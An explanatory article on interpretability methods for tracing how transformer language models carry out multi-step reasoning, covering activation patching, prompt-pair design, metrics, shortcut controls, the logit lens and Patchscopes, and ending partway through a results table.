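# Circuit-level attribution of multi-step reasoning in transformer language models

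## Attention, circuits and reasoning steps inside a transformer

Circuit-level attribution means explaining what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. Researchers pick one behaviour, propose a small set of parts that produce it, and test the proposal by interfering with those parts while the network runs. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research aimed at reverse-engineering trained networks. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

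Multi-step reasoning is hard to trace. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model continues with "Austin" and never mentions Texas. One part of the network may have identified Texas and a later part used the result, or the model may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. The answer is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

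### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). At every token position, each layer computes one update from an attention sublayer and one from a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, and adds both to the vector already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as a sum, leaving out bias and normalisation terms:

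$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are the attention and MLP updates. Carried through all $L$ layers, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything that any layer ever added:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Whatever layer 3 adds is still available to layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Attribution is feasible because the stream is a sum, and each part of the model contributes its own term that an experimenter can remove or replace. The terms aren't independent, though. Each layer computes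 its update from the current stream, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones.

An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Take one head, and let $i$ be the position that receives information. The head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream at $i$, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

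$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{j'\le i} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_h}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. If there are only two positions and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it takes and in what form it outputs it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, which is relevant later because some methods explain only one of them.

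MLPs work on one position at a time, so only attention can move information between positions, and only forwards. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so nothing at the "capital" position can depend on which city the prompt names. The model can combine the request for a capital with the city only at "Dallas" or at the final word, "is".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation from input to logits is called a forward pass, and each forward pass yields one token.

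### Two problems with a middle step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studied the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024. Someone solving it with a pencil would write two lines:

1. The state containing Dallas is Texas.
2. The capital of Texas is Austin.

Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated middle answer. Both facts have to come from the model's training, since the prompt supplies neither.

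The other running example needs no outside knowledge at all. It comes from *A Implies B* (2024), a study of propositional logic in Mistral-7B and in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. What is the truth value of C? A solver would go:

1. The variable to settle is C.
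2. The rule that ends in C is "A or B implies C", so the rule about D and E is a distraction.
3. The relevant facts are that A is true and B is false.
4. An "or" needs only one true part, so A is enough, and C is true.

After a few worked examples in the prompt, the models write a short proof that starts with "A is true". The experiments focus on the moment just before that first "A". By then the model must have gone from the variable to the rule, from the rule to the facts, and from the facts to a choice between A and B. In the "or" version of the problem, every incorrect proof goes wrong at this first token. Mistral-7B gets about 70% of the "or" proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%, so the task isn't trivial for models of this size.

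### Latent steps and written steps

A model can also write out its reasoning steps if asked, for example by writing "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the capital. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, calls reasoning inside the activations implicit and reasoning written as text explicit. Explicit reasoning is usually called chain of thought. A step that happens inside one forward pass and never appears as text is called a latent step.

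Once the model has written "Texas", the word is an input token that the next forward pass can use from the first layer. A latent result can only be used in layers above the one that computed it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) showed this limit in a six-layer transformer trained to find paths through small trees. The model solved 99.7% of the trees it had never seen. It started from the goal and climbed one level in each layer after the first, so it could climb at most five levels this way in a single forward pass. For longer paths, it climbed from several nodes in parallel and used a rougher heuristic.

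Large models are much better at latent reasoning steps than they used to be, but they are still inconsistent. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, with no written reasoning allowed. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, a much later model, got 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step questions right. Those scores rose to 60% and 34% when the question was followed by filler text, a count from 1 to 300. Google offers no way to turn that model's reasoning off, so there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

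The models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) were trained from scratch, and all of them could recall a person's birth year almost perfectly. When the question required identifying an intermediate person first, only Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts so that they couldn't rely on memorised answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. These failures are a reason to check that a model performs a latent step before looking for the circuit behind it.

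Models can still reason latently when they write out their reasoning. As *Physics of Language Models* points out, if each written step covers two latent hops instead of one, the same length of text could in principle reach twice the depth. The logic problem combines the two kinds of reasoning, since the model writes out a proof but does most of the work before writing its first word.

### Three things called an edge

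Researchers use the word "edge" for three different connections, and a good deal of confusion follows from mixing them up.

An attention edge joins two token positions within one head. Its strength is the weight $A_{ij}$ in the formula above. *A Implies B* describes a head in layer 19 of Gemma-2-9B. At the position of the queried variable, this head puts on average more than 85% of its attention on the concluding variable of the correct rule. Fully specifying this edge requires the layer, the head, the receiving position and the sending position.

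A component edge joins the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later one. The two needn't be in neighbouring layers, because every component adds to the same residual stream. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of these edges and counted about 32,000. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, apply the same sort of graph to models trained to write long chains of thought, with a node for each head, each MLP, the input embeddings and the logits. Along a component edge, the later component reads what the earlier one wrote at the same position, and information moves between positions inside the heads. The graph doesn't show positions unless the analyst gives every position its own node.

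Feature edges are the most abstract. A feature is a pattern of activation that often corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, and researchers extract features by training a second, sparser network to reproduce the model's internal activity. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

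where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear path from one to the other, through heads and through the residual stream. To get linear paths they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed for that prompt. The resulting graph therefore shows what moved between positions and leaves out why a head attended where it did. One feature edge can also stand for a crowd of attention edges. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note that the possible chains of heads between two features multiply exponentially with the number of layers between them. Their remedy is to compare features in adjacent layers only and to work out each head's share of the edge. An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" in a published diagram is thus no evidence that a single head does the job.

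### The basic experiments

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact off the residual stream without changing the model's computation. In their tree task, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to recover a whole parent-child link from the vector at the child's position. Its score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 (perfect) after it, which is good evidence that the first layer combines the parent and child information. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

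Showing that a model uses information in its activations requires an intervention. The standard one, activation patching, uses two runs. The clean run is on the prompt of interest, and the corrupted run is on a near-copy with a different correct answer. For example, replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the correct completion to Sacramento. Patching saves an internal activation from one run, writes it over the matching activation in the other, and lets the rest of the forward pass continue. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both the Dallas and the Oakland prompt call for a state capital, so patching between them will find parts that handle the place but miss parts that make the answer a capital.

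Most studies measure the effect with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it can detect components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits come out like this:

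| Run | Austin | Sacramento | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Dallas) | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Corrupted (Oakland) | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Oakland run, with the city position's layer-15 vector from the Dallas run | 14 | 10 | +4 |

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, puts such results on a common scale:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{4-(-2)}{6-(-2)} = 0.75$$

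Patching this one vector restored three quarters of the gap, so in this setting it is largely sufficient to change the answer from Sacramento to Austin. Patching the other way, from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt, tests whether the vector is necessary to keep the answer at Austin. The two tests can give different results. If the answer depends on two parts together, restoring one of them may do nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. The 0.75 score also doesn't show what the vector contains, which might be "Texas" or still only "Dallas".

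Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another by setting the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight becomes zero, and the other positions share what it would have been. Geva and colleagues did this to all the heads in several neighbouring layers. On single-step facts, such as who owns Beats Music, blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Knockout doesn't remove information that moved between the positions in earlier layers. It is a form of ablation, which means removing a part's normal contribution by zeroing it or by substituting an average or a value from another input.

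These experiments are meant to identify a circuit, a subset of the model's components and edges proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Analysts judge a circuit partly by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance remains when they ablate everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda add that circuits in most of this literature are not guaranteed to be the smallest subset that would suffice.

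### What it means for an edge to carry step two

Suppose someone claims that an attention edge from "Dallas" to the final "is" carries step two of the Dallas problem. This implies that the model has already computed Texas at the "Dallas" position, that this head moves the result to the final position, and that the answer depends on the move. The claim is also ambiguous, because the head might move "Texas" to the final position, where a later MLP retrieves the capital, or its own value and output matrices might turn Texas into Austin on the way. The second option is plausible, since Geva and colleagues found heads whose parameters encode this kind of mapping from a subject to its attribute.

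If cutting the edge changes nothing, that is evidence against the claim, though a backup route could be compensating. If cutting it does hurt performance, the edge might still be carrying something else the answer needs. Replacing the edge's value vector with the one from the Oakland run is a more specific test, because the model should then output Sacramento, whereas damage alone could produce any answer. But an edge that carried only the city's name, with both steps still to come, would also pass this test. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by suppressing Claude's "Texas" features and activating "California" ones, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path, so an edge can carry a real second step and still account for only part of the answer.

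The claim can fail in a more basic way if the computation has no separate second step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the order of the hops doesn't match the order of the layers, especially in longer questions, and argues that circuits lined up hop by hop can't be the general explanation. It proposes that models recall many related facts at once, with varying strength, and then extract the answer from them. *A Implies B* found both separate and combined steps on the logic problem. Mistral and Gemma had separate families of heads for finding the rule, moving it, processing the facts and deciding. Three-layer transformers trained only on this task reached nearly perfect accuracy, better than the large models, but used the same components to process the facts and write the proof.

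## Building prompts that change one reasoning step at a time

To find out whether a model separates its steps or merges them, researchers first have to commit to a guess about what the steps are. They usually write the guess as a small causal diagram, with one node for each thing the model has to settle and arrows from whatever settles it. *A Implies B* draws its logic problem as a single chain, from the queried variable to the decision. For two-hop questions, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, write each step as a function:

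$$b = g_1(a, r_1), \qquad c = g_2(b, r_2)$$

In the Dallas prompt, $a$ is Dallas, $r_1$ is "the state containing", $b$ is Texas, $r_2$ is "the capital of" and $c$ is Austin. The guess also includes which arrows are missing. The diagram has no arrow directly from Dallas to Austin, so it is wrong if the model has memorised that pair.

An experimenter can edit the city and both relations directly because they appear in the prompt. Texas doesn't appear, so changing it requires editing the city or the first relation, and either edit also changes something else. Isolating the middle step therefore takes several pairs of prompts.

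### Four edits to the Dallas prompt

The clean prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Each row below changes one word of it.

| Edit | New answer | Step it exposes | What it leaves invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Houston | Austin (no change) | The end of step one, where two Texan cities start to look alike inside the model | Everything after Texas |
| Dallas → Oakland | Sacramento | Both steps at once: whatever handles the place | The request for a capital; whether a part carries the city or the state |
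| state → country | Washington | Step one: what to look up about Dallas | The identity of the city; the request for a capital |
| capital → abbreviation | TX | Step two: what to look up about Texas | How the model gets from Dallas to Texas |

Changing Dallas to Houston leaves the answer as Austin, so the patching score, which divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, has a denominator close to zero and isn't useful here. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an internal quantity can serve as the outcome, such as a head's attention to one word or a probe's output. If the vectors for Dallas and Houston become more similar over the layers while those for Dallas and Oakland stay apart, the later vectors probably encode which state the city is in. The edit is also a good control. Patching Houston's vectors into the Dallas run should leave the answer as Austin, and if it doesn't,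 the patch itself is disrupting the computation.

The Oakland edit doesn't separate parts that carry "Dallas" from parts that carry "Texas". The country edit helps because it changes the bridge entity but keeps the word "Dallas". A part that matters under both edits, but not when "capital" is changed to "abbreviation", is a good candidate for carrying Texas. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) addresses the same distinction by comparing the two-hop question with each hop asked separately.

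### Keeping length and format fixed

Patching copies a vector from one position to the same position in another run, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. Oakland can replace Dallas only if the tokenizer splits both names into the same number of tokens. For this reason, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) generates its prompts separately for each tokenizer and keeps substituted names and answer choices to a single token.

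The position where the two prompts first differ, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the divergence index, also matters. No position can attend to a later token, so every activation before the divergence index is identical in both runs and patching it has no effect. If each word of the Dallas prompt is one token, changing the city leaves only the last two of its eight positions to study, while changing "capital" leaves seven.

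The prompt format is harder to keep fixed in longer problems. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, study models that write out logical proofs, where the choice of the next rule depends on the content of the rules and on the premise just selected. They build separate prompt pairs for each influence. To change the rules, they give the correct rule a condition that nothing satisfies and move its old content to an unused rule, so the same inference now has a different rule number. To change the premise, they leave the rules alone and swap in a premise that triggers another rule. Both changes keep the prompt the same length and should make the model pick a different rule.

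Building prompt pairs is slow. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has stayed with a handful of standard tasks because the pairs are hard to build. Eleven of the 13 discovery algorithms in *CircuitKIT*, their software library for circuit analysis, need paired prompts.

### What stays the same stays hidden

If a part of the model gives the same output on both prompts, patching replaces a vector with a copy of itself, so the measured effect is exactly zero no matter how much the answer depends on that part. This is why the Oakland edit doesn't reveal which parts make the answer a capital.

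An analyst can choose what to ignore by keeping it the same in both prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre traces the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian traces the language, and asking for the country instead of the city traces which fact the model looks up. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that the choice of corruption also affected what kind of mistakes a model made. Gemma-2 2B had to capitalise a word after seeing some examples. When the corruption disturbed the rule but left capitalised outputs in the examples, the model's wrong answers were still capitalised words, but when it disturbed the outputs too, the model produced other kinds of token.

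Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow prompt edits for exploring and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses both. For a task about matching items to their attributes, it replaces only the item in the final query. For arithmetic, it replaces the whole problem with an unrelated one of the same length. The broad edit disturbs nearly everything the task uses, so it misses fewer parts of the circuit, but it shows little about what each part does.

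Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task under study. That seems right, since "the Dallas circuit" is shorthand for the parts of the model that distinguish Dallas from whatever the experimenter replaced it with.

### Noise or a different word

In some early experiments, researchers didn't use a second prompt. They ran the clean prompt again with random Gaussian noise added to the key word's embedding, which blurred "Dallas" without turning it into another city. This method works on any prompt and needs no matching word.

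In 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding noise and replacing tokens. In a search for the layers behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as token replacement did. A second experiment suggests why the higher peak may not be more accurate. GPT-2 Small had to finish sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made the same heads copy "John" instead. Adding noise to the second "John" left them with 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise therefore removed the information and also disrupted the mechanism that would have used it, so a patch has to repair both.

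Noise has practical drawbacks too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise level is slightly lower. A noisy prompt also has no correct answer of its own, so researchers have to get the wrong answer for the logit difference from somewhere else.

Token replacement has since become the usual recommendation, and Mueller and colleagues build their benchmark on it. They argue that it sets each component only to values it would take on some real input. The choice of replacement still affects the resulting circuit. In a protein model, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that circuits from every replacement scheme shared a core but differed in size. Noise remains a fallback when no replacement aligns with the original prompt's tokens.

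### Choosing what to measure

Take the invented numbers from the earlier patching example, and suppose that Austin and Sacramento share all the probability between them. The alternatives to the logit difference are the probability of the right answer and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution $P$ with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P)=\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

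| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share of gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +6 | −2 | +4 | 0.75 |
| Probability of Austin | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence from clean run | 0 | 2.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The gap looks closed by two of the three measures, but a quarter of it remains in logits. Probability flattens near 1 and exaggerates changes in the middle of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

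Probability also can't fall below zero. In the John and Mary task, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so a head that works against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03. One such head scored −0.022, short of the experimenters' threshold of about −0.027. They would have missed it using probability alone, but it showed up in the logit difference.

The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch only disrupts the corrupted run, leaving Austin and Sacramento with equal logits, the difference rises from −2 to 0 and the patch scores 0.25 without having restored anything about Dallas. Checking the two logits separately catches this. The choice of wrong answer matters too. If the edit changes "capital" to "abbreviation", the comparison is between Austin and TX, and any part of the model that favours city names over abbreviations will affect the score.

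KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and it detects changes in either direction, but it also detects changes unrelated to the reasoning step being studied. Accuracy is too coarse for exploration, since a component can matter a lot without changing the answer, but it is a fair check on a finished circuit. Computing all of these metrics takes very little extra compute once the model has run, so there is little reason to report only one.

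*Layer-Order Inversion*, published in 2026, still adds Gaussian noise to the subject and tracks the probability of the right answer, so its intervention results are open to both criticisms above. Its main evidence that later answers can appear before earlier ones comes from decoding the model's activations, which uses neither the noise nor the probability measure.

### When the model skips the middle step

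Even a well-built pair of prompts can't guarantee that the model uses a middle step. If the model had memorised Dallas with Austin and Oakland with Sacramento directly, swapping the cities would change its answer in the same way.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. Its example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might output "United States" without working out that the year was 1984, either because that name often appears near hers (a subject–object shortcut) or because it often follows "the country of" (a relation–object shortcut).

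Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use a simple filter. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also try:

- "The spouse of the performer is", without the first entity
- "The spouse of Imagine is", without the first relation

The filter drops a question if the model answers "Yoko Ono" to either shortened prompt. For the Dallas question, the equivalent prompts are "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is". Across six models, the filter removed between 10% and 14% of the 82,020 questions.

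Yang and colleagues think this handles relation–object shortcuts but overlooks subject–object ones. That seems a little harsh, since the second test is meant to catch a link between the first entity and the answer. But the model's failure on a clipped, odd-sounding prompt is weak evidence that no such link exists. The link may depend on the full wording, or it may help the model answer the full question but be too weak to produce the answer alone.

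The filter also can't detect when a model has memorised the entire question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) followed a model through training and found an early stage in which the final answer became probable before the model had formed any clear representation of the bridge entity. Deleting part of the question could easily stop such a model from recalling the answer, so the question would pass the filter.

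The shortcut probably comes from training documents that mention both the first entity and the answer, so Yang and colleagues keep a question only if the two never appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stand in for the models' training data, which most companies don't publish. A question linking Dallas to Austin would fail this test. In an older dataset of questions about celebrities, 85% of the questions failed a similar check because the two names appeared together somewhere in one public corpus. These included all 468 questions that asked for the capital of a person's country. Across the models Yang and colleagues tested, success on two-hop questions was about three times lower with the shortcut controls than without them.

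Some of the remaining two-hop ability is real. OLMo 7B's training data is public, so the researchers could check every sequence. The model learned the separate facts behind 110 usable questions at some point. It answered 13 of these as two-hop questions, and for 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first.

Even this filter assumes that shortcuts come from two names appearing together, which Lin and colleagues give reason to doubt. They trained small models on facts of the form $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, plus the trivial task of repeating $b$. The models could then answer some two-hop questions they had never seen. The simplest model, which just adds up a score from each input token, did this without a middle step, because training on the separate facts had given each subject a direct score for its final answer. They then fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts and gave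 them prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leaves out the author. The probability of the right city rose for questions the models now got right, but only slightly for those they still got wrong.

That last result has another possible explanation, which also counts against the deletion filter. A model might complete the sentence about the novel by inferring that the sentence refers to the author. It would then be taking the middle step, and a filter that drops the question would discard a real case of two-step reasoning.

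Invented names avoid the problem of memorised pairs. *ImplicitHop* (2026) put facts about made-up entities in the prompt, and three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) chained up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy. The same models answered only 37–64% of real two-hop questions correctly from memory, though they knew every fact involved. Combining facts from the prompt is evidently easier, and a circuit that does it may not be the one that handles the Dallas example. Researchers who train their own models can instead calculate how many questions a shortcut could answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), direct links between the first entity and the answer could account for 528 of 6,133 test questions, or 8.6%.

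### Studying only the questions a model gets right

Most studies then keep only the questions the model answers correctly, because an experiment can't take away a preference for Austin that the model never had. Mueller and colleagues also want the model to do well on the corrupted prompts. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 70% of the time gets both prompts in a pair right only 49% of the time.

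Filtering can shrink the sample a great deal. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, GPT-J correctly answered both the question and all the single facts behind it in 408 of 2,877 cases. For four-hop questions, it did so in 42 of 680 cases, and the study's account of how GPT-J orders the steps of these questions is based on those 42.

The questions a model answers correctly aren't a random sample, either. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have a shortcut that always works, and the model solves 10% of the other 80 by reasoning. It gets 28 right, so keeping only correct answers raises the share of shortcut questions from 20% to 71%.

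Selecting questions the model answers correctly also shifts the subject matter. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of questions where the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% where it was a year. A circuit traced from its successes might be specific to countries. Biran and colleagues limit this bias by taking at most 100 correct questions for each type of bridge entity. They also keep a second set of questions that the model fails even though it can answer each hop alone. Comparing the two sets lets them check whether the model uses the same circuit when it fails and makes an error within it, or doesn't use that circuit at all.

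## Locating the steps of a multi-hop question by layer and position

Once researchers have questions that a model answers correctly, they can look for where each step happens. For the Dallas question, they look for the layer and token position where the model first represents Texas, and then where it first represents Austin. An eight-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 256 combinations of layer and position, each with a vector of thousands of numbers. Researchers mostly use two tools, the logit lens and Patchscopes, to translate these vectors into words.

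### The logit lens

A model already has a way to turn a vector into a word, which is the output matrix it applies after its last layer. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies that matrix early. It takes the residual stream at some middle layer $\ell$, skips all the layers above, and computes

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$.

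Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the vocabulary had only two words, and the output matrix scored Texas by the first number and Austin by the second. The vector (2, 1) would then give Texas 73% and Austin 27%. This reading is correct only if the middle layer encodes words the same way as the last layer. If the middle layer stored Texas in the second number, the vector (1, 2) would mean Texas, but the lens would give Austin the higher probability.

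*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift and reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. On one text, the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens partly fixes the problem by learning a separate map, $Ah + b$, from each layer's vectors $h$ to the last layer's.

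Both lenses are built to read the model's prediction of the next word, which makes them less suited to finding a bridge entity. At the position of "Dallas", the next word is "is", but the model may well represent Texas there without being about to output it.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed having the model describe its own vectors in ordinary text. For the Dallas question, the procedure goes like this:

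1. Run the Dallas prompt and save the vector at "Dallas" after, say, layer 8.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder "x". The usual names are Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's vector with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing, and check which entity it describes.

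The second prompt doesn't mention Dallas or capitals, so anything the model writes about them must come from the saved vector or from the model's own knowledge. The logit lens is a special case of this method in which the saved vector goes straight into the last layer.

Patchscopes can read early layers where the lenses mostly fail. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and decoded the last token's vectors from several early layers. Layers 1 and 2 produced a description of Wales, layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of a royal title, and layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself. A version of the method also predicted the model's next word better than both lenses from layer 10 upwards in all four models they tested.

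The drawback is that the second run can itself add facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their experiments relies on it. They put a country's vector into a prompt asking for that country's currency, and GPT-J named the right currency 51% of the time on average. A description prompt can also draw out related facts, even though it doesn't ask for a specific one. If a vector holds only "Dallas", the model might write that Dallas is a city in Texas, and a researcher who counts any mention of Texas would record the first step as complete.

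*Bridge Routing Heads* counts any mention of the bridge entity in the decoded text as a success. One of its published successes comes from a question about the founder of the developer of Windows Update, where the bridge entity is Microsoft. The decoded text described a computer running Windows XP Pro and then added that Microsoft created Windows XP Pro. The decoded vector may have held only "Windows".

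Changing "state" to "country" in the Dallas prompt would test whether the vector at "Dallas" holds the result of step one. If it does, the decoded entity should change from Texas to the United States. If Texas still appears just as often, it probably comes from the second run.

### When a readable result goes unused

As with a probe, even a correct reading doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that reason by feeding their own vectors back in as extra steps instead of writing words. The intermediate result became readable over these steps. But patching the later steps restored 0% of the lost performance, while patching the early ones clearly affected the answer.

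Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, ran into the same problem with attention weights. Their MechanisticProbe takes the attention from the last token to each part of the input, averages it over the heads in each layer, and gives the averages to a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier has to work out which statements in the problem are needed and at which stage of the reasoning each one comes in. To allow for lucky guesses, the probe rescales its score $F$ against the score from a randomly initialised model:

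$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

When GPT-2 was fine-tuned to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, its lower layers attended to the $k$ smallest numbers, and its attention singled out the right one only from about layer 10 of 12. For LLaMA 7B on short logic problems, a probe could identify the useful statements from the first two layers and their order in the reasoning from the middle layers. The probe could also identify the useful statements in school science questions from LLaMA's attention, with a score of 97%, yet the model answered only 56% of those questions correctly.

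Hou and colleagues therefore removed heads from GPT-2. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10% of heads most focused on numbers of a particular size. Removing 40% of the heads, chosen for their focus on particular positions in the list, made little difference. This is good evidence that the model needs the size-focused heads, though it doesn't show which of the two steps each head serves.

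A more direct test is to replace the intermediate result, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) did this with a model that reads images. When shown a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After an intervention on the components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such questions, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control.

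### The bridge in the lower layers, the answer above

The best-known study of where the steps of a two-hop question occur is by Biran and colleagues, who in 2024 applied Patchscopes to six open models, all now several generations old. From their 82,020 questions, they selected between 172 and 656 that each model answered correctly, and a similar number that it got wrong. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine" in the question about the spouse of the song's performer), and for the final answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which they found each one, and the average layer where it first appeared.

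| Model (layers) | Bridge, when model is right | Bridge, when model is wrong | Answer, when model is right | Answer, when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
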